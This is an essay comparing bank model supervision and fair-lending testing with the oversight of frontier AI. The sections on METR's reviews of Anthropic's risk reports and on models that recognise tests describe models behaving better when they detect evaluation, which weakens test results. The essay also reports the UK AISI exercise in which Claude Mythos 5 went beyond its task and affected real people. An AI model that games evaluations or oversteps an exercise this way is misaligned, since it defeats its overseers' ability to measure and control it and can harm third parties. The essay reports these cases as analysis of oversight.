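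The published version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), adds that banks underreported more when they had more to gain from it. It also finds that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. A Cato Institute research brief on the study argues for simpler and more transparent rules, but a simple rule treats safe and risky borrowers of the same type alike.

American evidence comes from syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Each bank estimates the risk separately, so researchers can compare estimates for the same loan. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern also held within each bank over time, so differences in how optimistic banks always are don't fully explain it. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate reduces the capital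 a bank must hold by more or is harder to dispute.

An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, put the gap between banks' estimates of default probability at up to one percentage point across a portfolio, which could raise the portfolio's capital ratio by as much as 33%. A slide presentation of the study instead gives a cut of up to 20% in risk-weighted assets (loans and other assets scaled by their risk), which would raise the ratio by up to 25%.

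Comparing banks' risk estimates shows which are low, but not which are right. A bank with little capital might have low estimates because it knows its borrower better. Plosser and Santos offer a decent test of this explanation. If low-capital banks had better information, their estimates should explain the interest rates on the loans at least as well as other banks' estimates do, but they explain the rates less well.

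### The London Whale

Statistics on thousands of loans can't show who inside a bank lowered a number, or why. The best-documented case of someone doing this is at JPMorgan, whose Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Rival traders nicknamed one of the office's traders the London Whale because his positions were so large. A Senate subcommittee and the bank's task force published long accounts of the affair in 2013.

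The office had a limit on its value-at-risk (VaR), the estimate of daily losses that banks back-test. In January 2012 its trades broke that limit and the limit for the whole bank. Management temporarily raised the bank's limit while the office finished a new VaR model. Staff there may well have sincerely believed that the old model overstated their risk. The bank's model reviewers approved the replacement on 30 January. For 27 January, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one $66 million, which put the office comfortably back within its limit.

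According to the task force, the man who developed the model had never built a VaR model. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The reviewers, under some pressure to hurry, approved it before the office had automated the copying. They had compared its estimates with actual profits and losses for only some of the days in a two-month period. Nobody noticed that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the model's estimate of volatility.

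The traders then tripled the portfolio, from $51 billion to $157 billion in net face value by the end of March. In late February the bank estimated, using a separate measure it calculated for its capital requirements, that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". On 10 May the bank announced losses of about $2 billion, went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

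Neither account shows that anyone planted the spreadsheet error, and it could have gone unnoticed without anyone intending it. It halved the reported risk, which solved a problem for everyone involved. If it had doubled the reported risk instead, the traders would have complained that day and someone would have found it. An examiner should therefore be most suspicious of a new measurement that arrives just as the firm breaks a limit and brings the firm back under it. Running the old and new models side by side for a few months would have taken little effort.

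### Comparisons, floors and independent tests

Supervisors have responded in several ways, none of which requires them to prove that a bank meant to mislead anyone.

Supervisors can ask many banks to assess the risk of the same portfolio. In a 2013 exercise by the Basel Committee, 32 large banks estimated the risk of the same borrowers. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. For the banks whose estimates differed most from the rest, the differences could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction. European regulators now run such comparisons every year. The method finds outliers, but it misses errors that all the banks share. The banks also know they are taking part in an exercise and can take more care over it than over their real books.

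A floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. Under the Basel Committee's 2017 reforms, a bank's models can't bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. Congress had already gone further in 2010, when it barred large US banks from using their models to get below the standard requirement at all. But once a bank reaches the floor, it gains nothing by replacing a risky loan with a safer one of the same type, even if its model measures the difference correctly.

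A floor for AI developers could be a set of safeguards that a company must keep however safe the model appears in the company's own tests. For example, the company might always have to monitor agents that can change its training code. Regulators would have no loss records to guide them, so they would choose these safeguards more crudely than they set the standard weights for loans. But even a crude floor would limit the damage if the company's measurements were wrong.

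Stress tests go furthest, because the supervisor measures the risk itself. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario for a severe recession, with paths for variables such as unemployment, house prices and share prices. It collects detailed data on each large bank's loans and trading positions, then uses its own models to estimate losses and income over nine quarters. The projected fall in a bank's capital ratio, from the start to the lowest point, helps set a buffer that the bank must hold on top of the minimum. A bank with excellent internal models can still need more capital if the Federal Reserve's models project a larger fall than the bank's own.

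### The argument over secret test models

For years the Federal Reserve described its stress-test models only in outline, and banks complained that they couldn't predict or contest a result that cost them billions of dollars in capital. Several business groups sued in 2024. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* reports that they claimed the secrecy violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. Hintze (2026) adds that the groups considered the capital requirements volatile and sometimes unjust. Their case was reasonable, because supervisors make spreadsheet errors too, and outsiders can't find a mistake in a model they have never seen.

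However, banks could game a published model. Suppose the model predicts losses of 4% on two kinds of property loan, but one kind would lose 8% in a recession and pays more interest for that reason. A bank that has read the model can move its money into the riskier kind, earn more and hold no extra capital. As banks adapt in this way, the test becomes less accurate. The higher interest rates in the German study suggest that banks can do this.

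In October 2025 the Federal Reserve Board (2025) asked for comment on its stress-test models, its framework for designing scenarios and the scenarios for 2026. Under the proposal, it would publish the models' equations, variables and assumptions and its reasons for choosing them, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. The Board would also write a disclosure process into its rules (Federal Reserve Board, 2025). The governors voted 6 to 1 to seek comment. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, regretted that the Board had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable. Her predecessor, Michael Barr, voted against the proposal. He warned that disclosure would weaken the tests and might encourage banks to reduce their capital, according to a summary by AllMind AI.

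The Board finalized the 2026 scenarios on 4 February 2026, but Hintze reported that week that the disclosure framework was still open for comment.

The case for secrecy is stronger with AI because developers collect much of their training data from the web and can train on published test questions by accident. A bank needs time and money to rearrange its loans around a published model. A testing body could publish its methods and scoring rules but keep the current questions private, letting outside experts check those questions in confidence. It could release the questions once it had replaced them. Developers could then contest the methods, scoring rules and old questions without seeing the current ones in advance.

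### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers already publish something like a bank's internal risk estimate. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risks that its models will act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings, speed up AI research beyond what people can manage, and help someone build chemical or biological weapons. In February the company rated the first of these risks "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

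Anthropic makes a chain of four claims about misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from some of what remains. It bases the claim about unknown misalignment on experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour.

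In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

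This is like judging a bank safe because it hasn't lent much yet. Depositors have good reason to feel secure this year, but the judgment is little evidence of how well the bank manages risk, and it will stop applying as the bank grows. Anthropic had already built Model 2, a more capable successor to the public Claude Mythos 5, and its staff were using it heavily. If the conclusion depends mainly on a model's limited capabilities, each new model needs a fresh assessment, and at some point the other arguments have to be sufficient without that one.

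METR had been making similar complaints for months. In a May review, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

METR returned to that subject in November with far more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is progress at twice the pace from before AI sped up the work. Anthropic's August report put the company below that threshold, though with less confidence than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between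 March 2024 and October 2025.

The bank studies would lead one to expect a case like this, in which a firm measures itself as just under its own limit and an outsider thinks it may be over. It is only one case, though, and an honest disagreement would look the same. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. Other people can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. In stress tests, banks complain that the supervisor's model is secret, whereas here the public can read the conclusion but has to trust METR about much of the evidence.

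METR also had no equivalent of the default rates that exposed the German banks. It could assess the argument and the evidence behind it, which is closer to a bank's review of conceptual soundness than to a back-test.

### Models that recognise the test

A bank may skew its risk estimates, but its loans don't perform better because an examiner is checking them. A frontier model might behave differently in a test if it can distinguish the test from real use, and then even an honest developer will get a misleading result.

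The closest parallel in finance to a model behaving differently when tested is window dressing, where a bank shrinks its balance sheet on the last day of the quarter because regulators will measure it then. Regulators can respond by using daily averages over the whole quarter, which works because the date is the bank's only clue and averaging removes it. But a model may recognize a test from an overly neat scenario, a fictional company with no history, or a task that resembles a published benchmark, and testers may not know which clue revealed the test.

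The 3/*n* bound of about 0.1% after 3,000 clean trials holds only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use. Suppose it recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 trials are evidence about real use, so the bound rises to about 1%. If it recognises 99%, only 30 trials are left and the bound is nearly 10%. Making the tests harder to recognise helps much more than running more trials of the same kind.

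Testers also don't know what share of tests a model recognises. They can count how often it writes in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test, but it may notice without writing this down. When it does voice suspicion, that doesn't prove the suspicion changed what it did.

These doubts have affected several assessments published in 2026. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. This directly affects the claim about unknown misalignment, which rests partly on behavioural tests.

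The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer Claude models did better when investigators tried them in the same kind of situation, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and the institute openly disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A bank supervisor who sees a lender's default rate fall doesn't have to consider whether borrowers repaid because they knew they were being measured.

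Finance's remedies don't address this problem well, because most of them work on the firm's incentives. A capital floor makes underreporting less profitable, and a fine makes it riskier. Danielsson and Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), point out that penalties, damage to reputation and bonus clawbacks mean nothing to an algorithm. They mean AI used by banks, which they expect to be very good at finding ways to reduce capital charges, but the point applies at least as well to a model under test. A regulator can fine a developer for hiding a bad result, but fining it for a result the model hid from everyone helps only if the developer could have found out.

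Developers can watch what models do in actual use, where there is no test to recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use alongside fixed tests, simulated deployments and adversarial audits. Real use gives the most relevant evidence, but the developer learns about a failure only after it has happened, which is acceptable for a rude answer but much less so for sabotage. Simulations built from records of real tasks can reveal failures earlier, as long as the model can't tell them from real use. Researchers can also look for a signal inside the model associated with recognising a test, suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

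Testers can also check their own methods by having one team train a model with a hidden flaw and asking a second team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, to find it. If the second team fails, a clean result from the same methods on a new model deserves little weight. Success is harder to interpret, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself in training.

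## Testing lending decisions for discrimination

A credit model scores applicants the same way whether or not an examiner is testing it, and the lender's files record what happened to every applicant. Examiners can therefore test for discrimination largely by counting the outcomes for each group. It is harder to work out which group each applicant belongs to and to decide what the lender should do if outcomes differ between groups.

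US law has traditionally recognised two kinds of lending discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended it. Courts test for disparate impact in three steps. The person challenging a credit model shows that it disproportionately harms a protected group, and the lender then shows that the model serves a legitimate business need. The challenger can still win by proving that a different model with a smaller disparity, called a less discriminatory alternative, would serve the same need. The CFPB abandoned disparate impact in 2026, but testers built their methods around these steps, and some other laws still use them.

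### From a surname to an approval ratio

Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, except on mortgages, where they have to ask. For other loans, testers estimate race from the applicant's surname and address. Suppose 40% of Americans with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 2 to 3. The applicant's neighbourhood is half Black and half white, but the country has about five times as many white people as Black people, so a Black person is about five times as likely as a white person to live there. Multiplying the odds by five gives 10 to 3, or a 77% chance that the applicant is Black.

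That is far too rough to establish an individual's race, but testers only need totals across thousands of applicants. The totals can still be skewed, because the method tends to miss Black applicants who have common surnames and live in mostly white areas, and their finances may differ from those of other Black applicants.

Next, testers compare outcomes. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the adverse impact ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. Testers then check whether chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap is nearly seven standard errors wide, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With 40 in each group, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors wide, and testers couldn't conclude much.

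Lending testers also need to decide how big a gap matters. An old rule of thumb from employment law sets the threshold at a ratio of 0.80 between the two groups' approval rates, and some testers use a stricter 0.90. For interest rates, they divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation across all borrowers. If Black borrowers pay 18% on average, white borrowers pay 17% and the standard deviation is five percentage points, the result is 0.2.

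A ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove that the lender broke the law. It is a reason to look for another model. Suppose the lender's analysts find one that predicts default almost as well and raises the ratio to 0.82. If white approvals stay at 60%, Black approvals rise to about 49%, which means 42 more approvals per 1,000 Black applicants. (The lender could reach the same ratio by cutting white approvals to 55%, which helps nobody, so testers should look at the approval rates as well as the ratio.)

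Under the three-step test, the lender might then have to justify keeping the first model. It would need to state the model's business purpose, measure how much worse the second model serves that purpose, and explain why the difference matters. If the second model raised annual losses from 3.00% to 3.05% on $100 million of loans, the lender would have to justify keeping the first model to save $50,000 a year. The second model's ratio of 0.82 is above the 0.80 threshold but below 0.90, so a tester using the 0.90 threshold would tell the lender to keep searching.

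Testers check separately for proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected trait. An input is a close proxy if it helps the model solely or largely because of its link to the trait. The length of someone's credit history predicts their age well, but that doesn't by itself make it a close proxy, because it also indicates how they handle debt. A lender can weaken a risky input without removing it, for example by treating every account older than ten years as exactly ten years old.

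### Apple Card and the like-for-like comparison

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, raised both women's limits within days, and New York's financial regulator began an investigation.

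The New York State Department of Financial Services ran a regression, which compares applicants while adjusting for other differences between them, on data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants for the Apple Card. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no unlawful discrimination, intentional or otherwise. The bank that issued the card could explain its decision on every person who had complained to the department. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit scores, or only one of them was named on the mortgage. The department did fault the bank's customer service and its failure to explain credit limits to customers.

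The couples' complaints were reasonable grounds for an investigation, but only someone with the power to demand the whole file could settle the question.

A like-for-like comparison is good at detecting whether a bank holds women to a different standard, but worse at detecting whether a standard applied to everyone is itself unfair to women. If wives have thinner credit histories because banks put mortgages in their husbands' names, and a lender gives lower limits to people with thin histories, a regression that controls for credit history won't show the resulting gap. The New York State Department of Financial Services noted that its findings didn't disprove unequal access to credit more generally.

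### The dispute over Upstart's alternative model

The most detailed public test of a lending model used the broader comparison. Upstart's platform uses machine learning to price and approve consumer loans, partly based on applicants' education. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected that this could penalise graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart agreed to give an independent monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, access to its model and data. Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores before testing began.

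Relman Colfax, the monitor of Upstart's lending model, compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness, reasoning that even a legitimate criterion might have a less discriminatory substitute. Its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports an approval ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants. No single input appeared to be a close proxy for race, sex or age, but the monitor couldn't rule out proxies that the model created by combining inputs. Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide problem with roots in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News's *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

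The civil rights groups and Upstart later announced in *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (Protect Borrowers, 2024) that the monitor had found no pricing disparities. That was a little generous, because the monitor had found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants paid somewhat higher rates, though the differences were below its threshold of 0.30 standard deviations.

The monitor's statisticians looked for alternatives by retraining the model many times with different combinations of inputs and different settings. They measured each version's accuracy and approval ratios, and two versions stood out.

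| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Applicants accepting a loan | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |
| Identifying borrowers who default | About the same | Missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer good borrowers |

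The profit figures assume that the predictions of Upstart's original model are exactly right for every borrower, but the model tended to overpredict defaults, so some of the people it turned away would have repaid.

To decide how much extra error was acceptable, Relman Colfax tested the original model on five slices of data and calculated a standard error of about 10 points for its average score. It reasoned that an alternative whose error was no more than 10 points higher would perform within a range Upstart had already accepted when it launched the original. Model 2 was within this limit, but Model 4 exceeded it.

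Upstart objected that this was the wrong comparison. It tests two models on the same slices and measures the difference between them directly. If two runners each run five courses of different lengths, their times will vary by minutes from course to course, even if one runner is always five seconds slower. Upstart's method would detect that gap, while the monitor's would treat the runners as equal.

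Upstart is right about how to detect a difference. The monitor answered that a real difference can still be too small to matter. Its evidence came from an experiment with a simplified model, in which the alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to build it but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the statisticians had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

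Oddly, the monitor's margin also shrinks as testers use more slices, to about 5 points with 15 slices. How much accuracy a lender should give up surely depends on what that accuracy is worth rather than on how thoroughly testers measured it. Relman Colfax also describes a more sensible approach that some lenders use. If a lender tolerates a 5% drop in performance before rebuilding a model, it can accept the same drop to get a fairer model.

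A worse problem with Upstart's standard is that a company will hardly ever adopt an alternative model if it has to be equally accurate. The company trains its original model to score as well as possible on one measure, so almost any alternative will score lower on that measure. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), warned that testing under such a rule could become "window-dressing". Upstart says its approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

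The monitorship ended with this disagreement unresolved. The monitor could publish its disagreement but could not order Upstart to do anything, though Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. Upstart never had to decide about Model 2, because it had updated its own model before the monitor finished the analysis.

### Examiners who built their own alternatives

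The CFPB had the power that Upstart's monitor lacked. In the credit card examinations it described in January 2025, its teams measured gaps in approvals and prices and also rebuilt the lenders' scoring models with free, publicly available debiasing software, keeping the same type of algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully and predict about as well. The examiners then directed the lenders to search for such alternatives themselves, document the business need for each model, and record why they chose the version they used.

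This is among the better evidence that fair lending supervisors can find what a firm has missed. The lenders had the data, the staff and a legal duty, but they hadn't searched adequately. The bureau didn't publish accuracy figures, ratios or names, so outsiders can't tell whether "comparable" performance would have satisfied a company like Upstart. The lenders had begun setting up searches when the bureau published, but it is not known how many applicants eventually got a different decision.

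Examiners found that some car lenders used models with more than 1,000 inputs and had no adequate process for reviewing those inputs before use. The lenders kept an input if it seemed to add any accuracy, even when their own analysis linked it to a protected trait. Checking 1,000 inputs one by one is tedious but possible, but they also form 499,500 pairs, and a machine-learning model can use any pair.

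### Earnest and the variable that judged the college

The Massachusetts attorney general accused the student lender Earnest of never testing its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle the case (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The company denied the allegations.

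Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average default rate among borrowers from an applicant's college. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. The rate may well predict default, but using it lowers a reliable borrower's score because others from the same college defaulted. The Justice Department brought a similar case against another lender, SouthEast, which until April 2021 refused to refinance loans for graduates of colleges with default rates above a certain level.

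The state also objected to how Earnest had trained its models. Earnest's underwriters had wide discretion, and they discussed their own biases in internal messages. Earnest designed a later model at least partly to reproduce such decisions. A statistician who checked only whether that model matched its training data would have found that it worked. The state also alleged that Earnest automatically refused applicants without a green card and gave inaccurate explanations to people it turned down.

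*Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest, requires the company to test its underwriting models every year and after events such as a model update, and to keep an inventory of the models with their training data, dates of use and test results. These are ordinary parts of model risk management, and Earnest should have had them from the start. It stopped using the Cohort Default Rate in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement, so anyone it wrongly refused in 2016 had long since borrowed elsewhere or gone without a loan.

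### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability as far as the law allowed. The OCC removed disparate impact from its fair lending examinations that summer. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B and received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed.

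CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the rule deletes the "effects test" from Regulation B and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate impact. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. It takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

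On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the changes (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig think it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency, so neither the bureau's old reading nor its new one binds them.

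For now, a CFPB examiner can't use the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to make a lender switch from a model with a ratio of 0.75 to a comparably accurate one with a ratio of 0.82. The examiner can still act on intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages but not credit cards or car loans. States can use their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest, though part of that case relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and would be harder to bring today. A lender also has to consider that a later administration could reverse the rule or a court could strike it down.

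### Should lenders answer for disparities they didn't intend?

The bureau relies mainly on the statute's wording. Congress prohibited discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, and the bureau concludes that this phrase doesn't refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The bureau also points out that the Supreme Court has never held that every antidiscrimination law allows disparate impact claims, as Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* notes. But for nearly 50 years, regulators had read the act as covering effects.

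There are also practical objections. Groups differ in income, debt and credit history, so an accurate model will usually produce some disparity, and the lender didn't create those differences. Choosing a model because it approves more Black applicants is a decision about race, which can expose the lender to a claim of disparate treatment. Looser lending can also hurt the people it is meant to help if they can't repay. Even Upstart's monitor, which favours disparate impact testing, knew of no court or agency that had set how much accuracy a lender must give up.

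Supporters reply that an algorithm has no intent to discover. A model with 1,000 inputs can discriminate without anyone at the lender wanting it to, and a rule against intentional discrimination won't cover that. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the change guts the bureau's fair lending enforcement.

The evidence from the examinations and Upstart favours the supporters on one point, that some disparities serve no purpose. Examiners found better options for most of the card models they reviewed, and Model 2 was about as good as Upstart's own at spotting defaulters. A lender that could shrink a disparity with almost no loss but declines to is hard to defend. The objections are stronger against Model 4, which would have cost investors an eighth of their expected profit and approved more people who would default.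 A duty to search for alternatives, with a stated tolerance for lost accuracy, would meet most of the objections, but liability for the ratio alone would not.

Under either regime, a lender that tests its model creates a record of any disparity, which a plaintiff can later use against it, so some lenders may prefer not to test. Lenders didn't have this choice when examiners required the test.

### Language models as loan officers

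These methods work because the lender makes a defined decision about each applicant, the law names the groups it protects, and everyone agrees that approval is better than refusal. These conditions still hold if a bank uses a general-purpose language model to assess loan applications. Testers also gain a new tool, because they can submit the same application to the model twice, changing only the applicant's race.

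*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used real mortgage data to test models from several companies. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. In the main tests, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. When the researchers told the models to decide without bias, the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank.

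A year earlier, Tamkin, Askell, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had found something close to the opposite in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of decision, including whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's age, race and sex. The model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so neither result describes a model that a bank would use today. But the studies show how much the result depends on the model, the task and the wording of the request.

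A clean result for one use is therefore weak evidence about others. If one sentence in the instructions can remove a racial gap, another can presumably bring it back, and each bank writes its own instructions. A model that ignores race when the form states it might still react to a name, a dialect or a college mentioned in a cover letter. Swapping the race on the form also tests only for disparate treatment. A model could pass that test and still refuse applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and testers would notice this only if they compared approval rates across the bank's actual customers.

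Outside lending, the definitions this method needs are often missing. If a chatbot advises people on whether to take out a loan, it isn't obvious whether encouragement or caution is the favourable outcome. For most uses, nobody has listed the groups to compare, and developers often don't know who their users are. Testing everything would also produce false alarms. A developer that checked 20 uses for five groups would make 100 comparisons and, at the usual 5% significance level, should expect about five false alarms even if the model had no bias.

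The bank is therefore the right party to test a language model used in lending, because it has the applicants, the model's instructions and the lending decisions. It would use the developer's change log to know when to test again.

The search for alternatives could itself be useful to developers, including for harms other than discrimination. Before a release, a company usually has several candidate versions of a model and its safeguards. A supervisor could ask whether any of them was about as useful as the chosen one but gave less help to people attempting cyberattacks, and require the company to record the reasons for its choice. The company would need to measure both harm and usefulness, and it would have to agree with the supervisor beforehand on how much usefulness to give up to reduce harm. Otherwise, they would repeat the Upstart dispute. They would also have to work faster than Upstart's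 monitor did, because if the company replaces the model before the analysis is finished, the supervisor can influence only how it chooses the next one.

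## Requiring reasons for automated decisions

Disparity tests compare groups, so they don't show why a lender refused a particular applicant. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has separately required US lenders to give applicants they refuse a statement of specific reasons, known as an adverse action notice, or tell them how to get one. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, cuts a credit limit or refuses to raise one.

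Congress had two main aims in requiring lenders to give reasons, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders who know they will have to explain their decisions should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or get a mistake corrected.

Bank validators now also use explanations of credit models to look for flaws, and an examiner might hope to use them to catch a lender that is hiding something. But an explanation that is good enough for an applicant can be useless when the firm wants to deceive.

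### From a scorecard to a reason code

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It must give its principal reasons, and under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of Regulation B, these must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help. Regulation B doesn't let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

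A lawful notice can still be fairly uninformative. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently, and it never has to explain why a factor predicts default. But if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the decision, the notice must name it, even if it seems an odd reason.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit bureau's score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Copying those factors doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because they explain the score but not necessarily the refusal.

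With a traditional scorecard, an applicant earns points for each factor. To find the reasons for its decision, the lender compares those points with other people's average points for the same factor. The factors with the biggest shortfalls become the reasons, which lenders usually store as standard phrases called reason codes. The official interpretation accepts two comparison groups: applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and all applicants.

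| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 5 | 95 | 35 |
| Share of card limits in use | 25 | 50 | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 45 | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Recent applications for credit | 45 | 42 | None | 40 | None |
| Total | 160 | 202 | | 235 | |

A lender that gives two reasons would name card use and the age of the oldest account if it compared the applicant with people who barely passed, but payment history and card use if it used all applicants for the comparison. Both notices would be lawful and true. The first comparison is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to be approved next time.

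### The CFPB's circulars on complex models

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even if their models are complex, and can't use a model that prevents them from doing so. It added in a footnote that explanations produced by software after a decision only approximate the model, so a lender must be able to check that they are accurate, which may not be possible with some models.

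The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against just ticking the closest reason on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample notices. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, the lender probably can't give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if it thinks the profession predicts income. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where he shops can't just write "purchasing history" and would probably have to name the type of shop or goods.

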